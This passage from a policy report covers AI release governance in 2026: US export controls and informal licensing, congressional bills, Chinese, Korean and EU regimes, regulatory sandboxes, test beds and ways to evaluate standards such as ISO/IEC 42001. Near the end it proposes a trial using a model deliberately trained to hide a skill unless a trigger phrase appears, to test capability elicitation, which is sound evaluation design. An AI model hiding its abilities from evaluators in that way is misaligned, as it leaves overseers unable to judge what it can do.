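The order also rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security, another legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a new statute or an existing power, and the order invoked none. Export control law is an existing power, and the Department of Commerce used it ten days after the signing:

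- On 12 June the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but its effect was wider, because Anthropic withdrew both models from public access. They returned on 1 July.
- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It told the public that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.
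- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at a progressive think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" in two articles, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress and a later piece for Lawfare. In the first, Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to the method. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request from the same government as optional.

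That inference is reasonable, though OpenAI may also have shared some of the government's concern about the model. "Licensing" describes the outcome better than the procedure. A company that applies for an ordinary licence knows what it has to prove, roughly how long the decision will take and where it can appeal. In the summer of 2026, the developers had the burden of seeking approval without those protections.

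### When the criteria are unpublished

In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Earlier that year, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, had described approvals to Politico as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," according to PYMNTS. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" made through interventions in particular companies.

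Secrecy affects the developer first, because its engineers cannot build safeguards to meet a requirement they have not seen. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers, so a company may learn its own result. But a commentator in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that most staff at AI companies lack the security clearances needed to read classified details. The people who could fix a weakness may therefore know little about it.

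Challenging a decision is also hard. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. Even where a court can hear a case, a company would struggle to argue that an agency had misapplied a threshold the company cannot see. No outsider can check whether the government treats competitors alike. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public could not find out if the list of trusted partners were secret.

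Secrecy can also leave a test's faults uncorrected. If a test is published, statisticians might show that it was too small, or security researchers might show that it missed the most dangerous skills. Only people with access to a classified benchmark can criticize it this way. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the agencies that now influence releases follow NIST's advice on testing.

The risks of leaked questions and hacking methods justify hiding the tasks, but not which kinds of ability the test covers, what level triggers a restriction, how long a review can last, who decides or how a company can appeal. Those details can be published without revealing the tasks, just as a school can publish its syllabus and pass mark without publishing the exam paper.

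The EU's July amendment shows that a regulator can work under disclosure obligations. When the AI Office finds that a system it supervises breaks the rules, it must publish the decision, including the company's name and any penalty. The company has a right to see the evidence in the Office's file, subject to limits that protect confidential information.

In September the White House moved from individual requests to a collective accord with six companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding and says that on 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for its four central goals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*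 (Stan, 2026). Company board reviews and standards for controlling models are due in January.

The companies are to hire auditors before they settle the standards the auditors will apply. A company that employs its auditor and helps write the criteria could use both roles to get a favorable result. Publishing the January standards would let outsiders judge how demanding they are. It could also give the accord some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about what they do.

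### Three bills before Congress

Members of Congress have responded with bills that would give release decisions a basis in law. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have written the US centre into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but its wording could also have overridden the three state laws on frontier developers. The three main proposals in December would leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

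| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Condition for a model | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government-set safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

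Technical documents would play a different role under each act. Without binding federal standards, verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have to rely on texts such as developers' own frameworks, industry practice or NIST's guidelines. Whoever wrote the most widely accepted of these would gain considerable influence. Under the MONITOR Act, the evidence applicants must submit would matter most, and a reporting template like the one in AI 800-2 could become part of the application. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the pass mark.

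The SAFE AI Act would also let the US centre require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". That would turn an advisory body into one with great power over AI companies. Enforcing such bounds would require a measure of general capability that developers could not easily game, and the dispute over perplexity suggests that nobody has one yet. Hashim and colleagues see the bill's biggest problem as the 18 months most of its measures would take to come into effect, but that is a short time to write test methods that can hold up in court.

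None of the bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Pressure for binding rules had been growing since the summer. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards and to require independent audits.

### Public pass marks in China, certification in Korea

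China gives standards force through registration. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public has to satisfy the internet regulator, which expects the results of a security assessment. The committee TC260 wrote the criteria, first as a technical document in 2024 and then as a formally voluntary national standard, in force since November 2025. Under the 2024 document, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and answer nearly all of a set of harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would fail.

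Much of the Chinese testing concerns political content and social control, so it is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. But Chinese companies can read the pass mark before they apply, which American developers could not do in the summer of 2026. A separate, mandatory standard has specified how services in China label AI-generated content since September 2025.

Korea relies more on encouragement. Its AI Basic Act has the government support voluntary verification and certification of AI, and public bodies that use "high-impact" systems are to give preference to certified ones. The science ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. For now, public contracts may give Korean suppliers more reason to seek certification than penalties do.

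### Who decides what is safe enough

Under all these arrangements, technical bodies make some public choices. Supporters of delegation argue that legislators lack the knowledge to write test methods and cannot amend a statute each time a model improves. European lawmakers have worked this way since 1985, setting essential requirements for products and leaving the details to standards organisations. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues add that lawmakers cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance. Regulators, companies and assessors learn what an abstract duty means by trying to apply it, and fixing the technical rules too early can cut that learning short. Their argument favours flexible standards, but these may be of little help to a small company that must comply by a fixed date.

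Critics argue that decisions about bias and acceptable risk are political, and that industry is overrepresented on the committees that would make them. A principle of EU law from the 1958 *Meroni* judgment limits how far an institution may delegate discretionary powers to outside bodies. Defenders of harmonised standards answer that the Commission decides whether to cite a standard and that companies may comply in other ways. The second answer is weaker in practice, because other ways of complying can be slower, more expensive and less certain.

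The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish case about defective stone under a building, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. In 2024 it applied that reasoning to a request two non-profit groups had made to the Commission for four toy-safety standards, which standards bodies sold. The Court found an overriding public interest in releasing them, because people must be able to find out what the law requires. The same principle will apply to the standards that JTC 21 writes once the Commission cites them. Standards organisations dislike this principle because sales help fund their work.

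A case on cigarettes shows why the choice of test method can matter to the public. EU law limits the tar and nicotine a cigarette may emit and requires manufacturers to measure them with ISO methods. Dutch campaigners argued that the measuring machine left open tiny holes in the filter that smokers cover with their fingers and lips, so people inhaled much more than the test recorded. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice upheld the law but held that ISO standards not published in the Official Journal could not bind the general public, although they could bind companies with access to them. How much protection the legal limit gave depended on the test method. An AI evaluation can similarly understate what a model can do if evaluators make too little effort to bring out its abilities.

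ARI's blueprint tries to separate the choices governments can delegate from those they should keep. Accredited private verifiers could eventually share the technical task of checking whether a developer follows its published framework. ARI would never delegate the decision about whether the framework is good enough, which is a public judgement. The regulator would set minimum standards using technical analysis from the US centre and developers' knowledge, but developers would not write the rules.

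This division is better than one between law and technology, but the cigarette case shows that the two sides will still overlap. A verifier that chooses an easy test can make an inadequate framework look adequate, so a regulator that keeps the final judgement must also approve the methods and be able to withdraw approval. The EU has a similar procedure for harmonised standards. A member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or remove the standard's legal effect.

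## Trying out standards in sandboxes and pilots

A regulator can try out a rule or test method with a few companies to find out whether it is unclear before companies have to follow it. People often call such trials "sandboxes", but they use the word for three different arrangements. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which firms try a product, and regulators try their rules, under agreed conditions for a limited time. An assurance pilot is a trial of testing methods on real AI applications, without any change to the law. In a laboratory test bed, suppliers build working systems to a standard or draft standard, and engineers check whether the parts work together.

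| | Regulatory sandbox | Assurance pilot | Laboratory test bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is under test | A product, and sometimes the rule it has to meet | A testing method | A technical design or draft specification |
| Who takes part | Companies and regulators | Companies that use AI, and specialist testers | Technology suppliers and government engineers |
| Effect on the law | Supervision, protection from fines or a temporary waiver | None | None |
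| How lessons reach the text | Exit reports, annual reports and official guides | A pilot report, then testing guidance | A practice guide, and corrections to the draft |
| Example | Spain's AI sandbox | Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot | NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence |

Completing a regulatory sandbox shows at most that a company can meet the rule with a regulator's help, not that the rule prevents harm. Similarly, two products that connect properly in a test bed may both be unsafe.

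### Entry, plan and exit in an EU sandbox

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Countries can set one up together, or join an existing one if it serves their companies equally well. A project goes through four steps:

1. **Application.** Under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, the national authority must use transparent and fair selection criteria and decide within three months. Small companies take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs.
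2. **Plan.** The company and the authority agree on the project's aims, conditions, methods and length. If the company wants to test the system on real users, the plan covers that too.
3. **Testing.** The company develops and tests its system while the authority advises it and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The authority can suspend or end the project if nobody can adequately reduce a serious risk.
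4. **Exit.** The authority writes a report on the activities, results and lessons. If the company asks, it also provides written proof of what the company completed successfully.

The company can later use these documents to help show that it complies with the Act. Assessors and market surveillance authorities must take them "positively into account" and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard creates, because an assessor can still disagree with the exit report.

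Authorities cannot fine a company under the AI Act if it keeps to its sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the project and gave guidance. The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others. Because the Act's requirements still apply in an EU sandbox, the sandbox is better for testing how a company can meet a requirement than whether the requirement is needed.

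Lessons can leave the sandbox through the exit report or the authority's annual report. The exit report may be more detailed, but the European Commission and the board of member states can read it only with the company's agreement, and the public can read it only if the company and the authority both agree. The authority must publish its annual report, or at least a summary of it. The annual report covers good practice, incidents and lessons, and can include recommended changes to the Act.

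Neither route leads directly to JTC 21, the committee that is writing the harmonised standards, but Article 58 says that sandboxes should make it easier for standards organisations to take part. A committee member who sat in on a project could report back on a confusing clause within weeks, much sooner than one who relied on the annual reports.

The dates make this worse. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company that applies immediately may not get an answer until early November 2027, and the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment start on 2 December. The country's first annual report would be due around August 2028, when the duties for AI in regulated products begin. The last sandboxes to open will therefore come too late to improve the first harmonised standards, though they could still influence revisions. Companies also have little reason to apply early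 for protection from fines, since most of the duties a high-risk system might break do not yet apply.

### Uneven preparation across Europe

The Commission has to adopt common rules on entry, monitoring and exit to keep national schemes consistent. It published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), and took comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The draft would let authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The EU's data protection supervisor sent comments in March (EDPS, 2026).

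The Commission had still not adopted the rules when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) came out in April. In July the European Union required the rules to also cover how the sandboxes are governed, including the role of data protection authorities.

Few countries had built a sandbox without waiting for the rules. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites an August 2025 count by the Parliament's researchers. Only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans.

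The researchers also warned that some authorities will have more resources than others, and that companies may deliberately choose a less strict sandbox. Article 58 makes that choice more valuable, because participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects across the EU. A company could get an exit report from a lenient authority and use it in a country with a stricter one. Mutual recognition is still worth having, since a small company can't go through 27 sandboxes. But it needs common minimum requirements for what an authority checks and what the exit report contains, and the Commission's rules are the obvious place for them.

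### Spain's twelve systems

Spain created a sandbox by royal decree on 8 November 2023, before the AI Act was law, to try out the requirements that the draft Act would place on high-risk systems. PwC's *Creación del Sandbox Regulatorio* (2023) describes the intended output as guides, based on evidence and experimentation, that would help companies comply, so the sandbox was meant to test the guidance as well as the products.

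The first call for applications was open for less than five weeks, from 20 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, according to the law firm ECIJA (2024). The government announced its selection in April, which comprised twelve high-risk systems according to AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for AI supervision. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) described two medical systems among them. One monitors patients through phone calls from a virtual assistant called LOLA. The other, from the company Made of Genes, combines clinical, laboratory and genetic data to estimate a person's risk of metabolic diseases such as diabetes.

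The first meeting was for up to 18 small and medium-sized companies and six start-ups, including one from France. The European AI Office also took part. Participants began with training and advice on the Act's requirements, and worked with drafts of the guides as they applied those requirements to their own systems.

AESIA published the guides in December 2025, while the sandbox was still running. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), which compiled an English version, lists sixteen:

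- Guides 1 and 2 introduce the Act. AESIA included summaries of the example systems that recur throughout the series.
- Guides 3 to 15 cover single subjects, such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, logging and incident reports.
- Guide 16 explains how to use a set of checklists to find gaps and plan how to close them.

The guides are not binding. The ministry describes them as a practical reference until the corresponding standards are approved (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026). A Spanish company that has to document a recruitment tool can work from an official text now, even though JTC 21 has not finished the standards. The July 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component and let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system, so the guides' earlier advice on those points is out of date unless AESIA has revised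 it.

*Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, reports that eleven systems completed the sandbox, which closed on 12 June 2026. Spain went from a decree to a full set of guides before any other member state had a sandbox running, which was an achievement. But the number of systems that finished measures participation, not whether the guides saved the companies time, whether two companies reading the same guide would do the same thing, or whether the systems became safer.

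The participants were also volunteers with staff to spare. One applicant, the head of a Madrid recruitment start-up, told the technology news site Sifted that with some financial support the company could hire another person to deal with the paperwork and the government. Companies without spare staff are the most likely to struggle with a guide, and a sandbox without funding will tend to miss them. The most useful product for JTC 21 would be a list of the passages that participants misunderstood and how AESIA rewrote them.

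### British and American plans to relax rules

The UK and the US have considered sandboxes that go further than the EU's, by changing or suspending rules for the companies taking part.

| Scheme | What a company gets | Who decides | How long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Advice, an exit report and protection from AI Act fines | National authority | Depends on the project | Required from August 2027 |
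| UK AI Growth Lab | Temporary changes to particular rules | The government or a regulator | A limited period | Proposal; call for evidence closed in January 2026 |
| US SANDBOX Act | A waiver or modification of federal rules | White House science office, after agencies review the request | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Bill, not law |

The British government proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025. The government named healthcare, professional services, transport and robotics in manufacturing as early candidates, and asked whether one central body or the existing regulators should run the scheme. The scheme could not relax some protections, including consumer protection, safety, workers' rights and intellectual property. The more ambitious part of the plan would need new legal powers, because ministers cannot set aside an Act of Parliament on their own.

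Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Under the bill, a company would tell the White House science office which federal rule it wanted waived, what risks the waiver might create and how it would limit them. The agency responsible for the rule would review the request, but if it refused, the company could appeal to the science office. Each year the office would also recommend which rules Congress should change or repeal.

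Both plans include a way to turn a successful waiver into a permanent change in the law, which is sensible if the rule turns out to be pointless. But a trial can also show that a rule is too weak, and neither plan includes a comparable way to strengthen the law in response. Success is also hard to judge, because a company that operates for two years without a reported accident may be safe, may have been lucky, or may have failed to notice accidents.

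Utah has gone further than either national government. In January 2026 its AI office agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew certain prescriptions. The trial is small, but it specifies in advance that doctors will check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate in similar cases would probably be below about 1.2%. The acceptable rate depends on the medicine, so someone should set it before the trial begins.

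### What Singapore learned from testing real applications

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot focused on how to test generative AI applications and did not change the law. The government's media and technology authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it set up, launched the pilot in February 2025. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. Each pair had to decide what could go wrong with a particular application and how to test for it.

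The report, published that May, gave four main pieces of advice:

- **Test what matters for the application.** A general benchmark rarely shows whether a hospital's summariser will leave out a drug allergy. The pairs often had to spend a good deal of effort deciding what to test before they could test anything.
- **Expect to make test data.** Few organisations had suitable examples ready, especially of rare or hostile uses, so testers had to write or generate them.
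- **Look inside the application.** A chatbot that answers from company documents can fail because it found the wrong document or because it misread the right one. The final answer alone may not reveal which.
- **Use AI judges carefully.** They make large tests affordable, but people have to design the instructions and check a sample of the grades.

The last point is consistent with the results of the institutes' joint tests. The advice about looking inside is the most useful addition for standards, because evaluations of frontier models usually cover only the model.

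Singapore used the pilot's findings in a draft Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models, which it released for public comment at the same time. The draft covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The authority planned to supply matching tests through Moonshot, its evaluation software. Going from trial to guidance took only a few months, and a company using the guidance can run some of the tests immediately.

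In July 2025 Singapore replaced the pilot with a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and extended it to AI agents. The scheme gives participants no relief from the law, so it is an assurance pilot despite its name. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues say that one of its explicit aims is to help people draft standards. Singapore contributes to ISO/IEC in the usual way, through its national standards body. Its experts can bring a record of what happened when companies tried to follow the advice, which committees often lack.

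Each pair in the pilot tested a different application in its own way, so nobody can compare the test methods directly or tell which is better. For example, an insurer and a hospital might both report that their tests were useful, even though a different tester would have found twice as many faults. The pilot was well suited to finding practical problems, which is what a draft standard needs first.

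### Building to a draft in a test bed

NIST has run a test bed for cybersecurity since 2012, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence in Maryland. Its projects usually go like this:

1. The center chooses a problem that many organisations share, publishes a description and takes comments.
2. It invites technology suppliers to take part. Those that join sign the same kind of research agreement as members of the NIST AI Consortium.
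3. The suppliers bring their products, and engineers combine them into a working system, called an example implementation.
4. The engineers check whether the system has the intended security features and record which standards and guidelines each feature supports.
5. The center publishes a practice guide with enough detail for others to build something similar.

For a project on "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request, even from its own users, 24 companies helped build 19 example implementations. If 19 combinations work, a buyer has some choice, and the guideline probably does not depend on one supplier's design, as it might if one company had shown it was feasible using only its own products.

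The center has also tried out drafts before NIST made them final. In August 2023 NIST published draft standards for encryption that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Suppliers put the draft algorithms into their products, and the center's engineers tested whether different companies' products could set up secure connections with each other. The center published early results that December, and NIST issued the final standards in August 2024. A few engineers can correct an incompatibility within days if they find it in the laboratory, but it is much harder to correct after millions of devices have gone on sale.

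AI agents are a natural next subject for the center, which wrote the paper on agent identity and authorisation that NIST circulated in early 2026. In a test bed, engineers could connect one company's agent to another's database and a third's access controls, then check whether the agent can read only the files its user is allowed to read. The test would give a clear result that other laboratories could reproduce.

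Test beds are much less suited to testing for dangerous capabilities. Testers can check whether a secure connection works, but they have no agreed right answer to compare against when they measure how much a model helps someone with virology.

### What studies of sandboxes measure

The most studied sandbox is the one Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened for financial technology in 2016. In its first two rounds the regulator accepted 50 of 146 applications, and 41 companies went on to test. It reported in 2017 that about 90% of the companies that completed testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch.

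Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later studied whether the scheme helped companies raise money. Companies entered in successive rounds, so the economists could compare those already in the sandbox with similar ones outside it. They found that entry raised the amount of capital a company attracted by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about 50%. The effect was larger for small and young companies, which investors know least about. They concluded that the sandbox probably worked by giving investors information and reducing regulatory uncertainty.

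This is good evidence on funding, although the regulator chose the companies and may have picked ones that investors would have liked anyway. It is little evidence of a rule's quality. Investors might put more money into a company because the regulator had clarified a useful rule, or because it had agreed not to enforce the rule. The first would help customers and the second would hurt them, but the company could raise the same amount of capital in both cases.

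Learning about the rule requires measurements other than money raised. For a clause on human oversight, an authority could give several companies the same clause and measure whether they arrive at similar designs, how many hours the work takes, and whether the human supervisors then catch errors planted in the system. A drafting committee could use these results, even though they make less impressive publicity than money raised.

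European governments are beginning to ask for better evidence. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on sandboxes in all fields. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The member states agreed on a non-binding text on 4 December. It calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

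The European Commission's *Promoting policy experimentation in Europe* (2026) applies a similar idea to public spending. It recommends trying a new approach on a small or temporary scale, then expanding it if it works and ending it if it does not. Most AI sandboxes so far have lacked a way to end an approach that does not work. A government that has announced a pioneering scheme will find it hard to report that it learned nothing from it.

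### Combining evidence from many authorities

One national sandbox will usually be too small to provide strong evidence about a draft standard. Suppose an authority gives 12 companies a draft clause on logging and none of them misreads it. If the companies are like a random sample, up to about 22% of all companies could still misread the clause, at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05. If 27 countries each ran the same test and again found no misreading, that upper limit would fall below 1%.

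The gain depends on every authority asking the same question and recording the answers the same way. If Spain records whether a company passed a checklist and another country writes a narrative report, nobody can combine the results. The AI Act divides the work among national authorities, assessors, the AI Office and several advisory bodies. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that one company's experience is too weak a signal to justify changing the rules, so intermediate bodies have to collect and interpret many experiences before the Commission can act. Each of these bodies can lose or distort information as it passes it on.

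They discuss some technical remedies, including a shared data format for the information that authorities exchange. This would make records easier to combine but would not settle what a word like "robust" means. Another remedy is the Sandbox Configurator, a proposed tool in which lawyers, engineers and regulators write the requirements and tests into one machine-readable file. Each group sees the parts it needs, and the software records every change. When the file stops changing from one round to the next, the participants have probably settled on an interpretation.

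That last sign can mislead, since participants may also stop changing a test because it is cheap and everyone passes. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn that groups with more expertise can steer this kind of negotiation towards whatever is feasible or good for the market, at the expense of fundamental rights. An authority could guard against this by showing the settled version to people outside the project, such as a group representing job applicants, before recommending the test to others.

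The purpose of a sandbox should also change over time. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues draw on research that separates exploratory sandboxes, which look for problems in unsettled rules, from confirmatory ones, which check whether a settled rule works. They favour exploration while the law is still uncertain. Spain's sandbox fits the exploratory type, which explains why its results are mostly advice. A confirmatory trial needs a fixed text, so it should wait until JTC 21 has drafts that it does not expect to change much.

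### Has a frontier developer tried a draft standard?

No frontier developer appears to have published a trial of a draft standard on one of its own models. Several exercises come close:

- In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found. Each used its own tests, so the exercise did not put a common procedure on trial.
- Open Loop, a programme that Meta supports, had more than 50 companies try out requirements from the draft AI Act. According to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, it found problems with how clear and workable the requirements on risk management, transparency and human oversight were. That is a trial of a draft text, but the participants were not applying it to a frontier model.
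- The AI institutes' joint tests compared methods on several models. The institutes ran them, and the developers did not have to change how they work.
- The US centre's agreements would allow it to try a draft guideline on an unreleased model. If it has done so, the results are not public.

The EU now has a legal setting for such a trial. The July amendment allows the AI Office to open its own sandbox for systems it supervises, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A chatbot from a frontier developer would qualify. However, the Office does not have to open a sandbox, and priority goes to small and medium-sized companies, few of which build general-purpose models. The sandbox would also cover the chatbot only as a system. Duties that apply to the model itself, such as testing whether it could help with biological weapons, fall under a different part of the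 Act.

A developer might refuse to join a trial because it could delay a release or reveal secrets. Using an older model that is already public would avoid most of these problems. The trial is meant to test the method, and an ambiguous instruction in a guideline will confuse evaluators whether the model is new or a year old. Only some questions, such as how many tokens the newest agents need to show their full ability, require the newest models.

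#### A baseline

NIST could run an experiment to check whether AI 800-2, its draft guideline on automated benchmarks, makes test results more repeatable. It would ask several teams to measure the same capability in the same model. Half, chosen at random, would follow the draft, and the others would use their normal procedure. If the draft helps, the first group's results should vary less than the second group's.

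The trial has to be fairly large. With five teams in each group, a standard statistical test would find a significant difference only if the spread without the draft was about two and a half times the spread with it. With 20 teams in each group, one and a half times would be enough. Even then, if the draft really reduced the spread by a third, the trial would detect this only about half the time. Forty teams is a lot for one capability, so it would make sense to have each team measure several.

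Without the second group, the trial would show only that teams using the draft got similar results. They might have done so anyway, for example because they all use UK AISI's Inspect software.

#### A failure criterion

NIST would also have to say beforehand which results would make it rewrite the draft. For example, it might commit to a rewrite unless the spread falls by at least a third and the extra work stays below a certain number of hours. Without such criteria, supporters could describe almost any outcome as encouraging. If the spread hardly changed, they could point to better documentation or, failing that, say that participants found the exercise valuable.

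Teams can agree closely on a wrong answer, so the organisers need at least one case in which they know the right one. A developer could supply a model trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. The developer can use the phrase to measure the hidden skill, and the teams have to find as much of it as they can without knowing the phrase. If teams that follow the draft find no more than the others, the draft's advice on bringing out a model's full ability needs work. A deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to find than one hidden naturally, so a good result would be encouraging but not conclusive.

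#### Published results

Finally, before they know the result, the organisers should commit to publishing it. They can keep dangerous questions secret and still publish the number of teams, the spread of scores, the hours spent, and each passage that teams interpreted differently. A developer will want to check the report for confidential details, which is reasonable if the developer has a short deadline and cannot veto the conclusions.

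Publication would also help the developer if a draft produces unstable results, because those results are much better grounds for asking NIST to change the draft than a letter from a trade association.

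## Checking whether a standard works and revising it

A trial of AI 800-2 could show whether the guideline makes test results more repeatable. It is harder to tell whether an adopted standard reduces harm. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written for NIST, found only a small and mostly descriptive literature on this question, even outside AI. One reason is that people in the field often treat publishing a standard as the goal. An earlier draft, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2024), quotes NIST's observation that most standards organisations do not track the impact of their finished documents.

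### A theory of change

Lane proposes borrowing methods that economists use to evaluate aid and social programmes. Evaluators begin with a theory of change, a written account of how each stage of a programme should lead to the next. For a standard, the stages are:

- **Inputs:** experts' time, existing research and the committee's infrastructure.
- **Activities:** drafting, commenting and voting.
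- **Outputs:** the published document.
- **Outcomes:** adoption, and the changes in practice that follow from it.
- **Goals:** fewer harmful failures, justified trust, lower costs and faster innovation.

A standards organisation controls only the first three stages, so counting meetings or published documents cannot show whether a standard works. Adoption is the main outcome to measure but is hard to observe. Lane suggests combining sales and download figures, citations, surveys of potential users, and checks on whether companies' published material follows the standard.

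The evaluators also need to estimate what would have happened without the standard, or with a different one. They should be independent of the people who wrote the standard, and should ideally start collecting data before it comes out. Nobody has yet applied this approach to a standard, and Lane offers it as a starting point for discussion.

### Applying it to ISO/IEC 42001

The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 is a good candidate for this kind of evaluation because outside auditors certify companies against it. The table lists what an evaluator would need in order to show that the standard reduced harm.

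| Link | Data needed | What is public in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt the standard | Certificates by date, country and company size | Unofficial estimates and company announcements |
| They change how they work | Risk assessments and repair times from before and after | Little beyond case studies |
| Their AI systems fail less often | The same independent tests on certified and uncertified companies' products | No known comparison |
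| People suffer less harm | Incidents, complaints and insurance claims for both groups | Incident databases that use different criteria |

The first link is the best documented. According to CEPA, a think tank, certificate holders include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. The training company NovelVista cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026, while ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, reported fewer than 500 early that year. Both companies profit from interest in the standard, and ISO has no official consolidated count to check their figures against. By comparison, Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security.

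The slow start is partly due to a shortage of accredited auditors. The American accreditation programme opened in January 2024 and has attracted 15 certification bodies, according to ANSI. The first edition of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for the auditors themselves, came out only in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). Britain and Japan accredited their first certifiers in January 2026. Figures from ISMS-AC (2026), a Japanese accreditation body, suggest that uptake could take many years. The number of organisations with information security certificates under its accreditation grew from 144 to 8,470 over more than two decades.

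A certificate usually lasts three years, with an audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). AWS obtained one in November 2024 for four named services and passed its first annual audit a year later with no findings. That is evidence about how AWS manages those services, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that a certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

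Evidence on the later links is weaker. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, in logistics and clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after companies implemented the standard. But reputation and trust can improve without any reduction in harm. If customers trust a certified product too much, they may even check its output less carefully.

### Finding a comparison group

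Comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones helps separate a standard's effect from improvements that had other causes, which a simple before-and-after comparison would include. Suppose serious failures per 1,000 products fall from 10 to 6 at certified companies and from 12 to 9 at similar uncertified ones. The rate fell by 4 at the certified companies, but it also fell by 3 at the others, perhaps because everyone had switched to better models. The best estimate of the standard's effect is therefore a reduction of 1 failure per 1,000 products. Economists call this method difference in differences, and it assumes that without the standard, the failure rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

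That assumption is doubtful when companies choose whether to adopt a standard. Lane's 2024 draft gives the example of the LEED standards for green buildings. Companies that helped write them and adopted them early probably already differed from other companies, so a simple comparison would overstate the standards' effect. The large technology companies that hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates also differ from most users of AI.

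Reporting can bias the result in the other direction. The standard requires companies to monitor their systems, so a newly certified company may record more failures simply because it has started looking for them. Evaluators should not rely on companies' own logs. Outside testers could run the same tests on both groups' products without knowing which companies had certificates.

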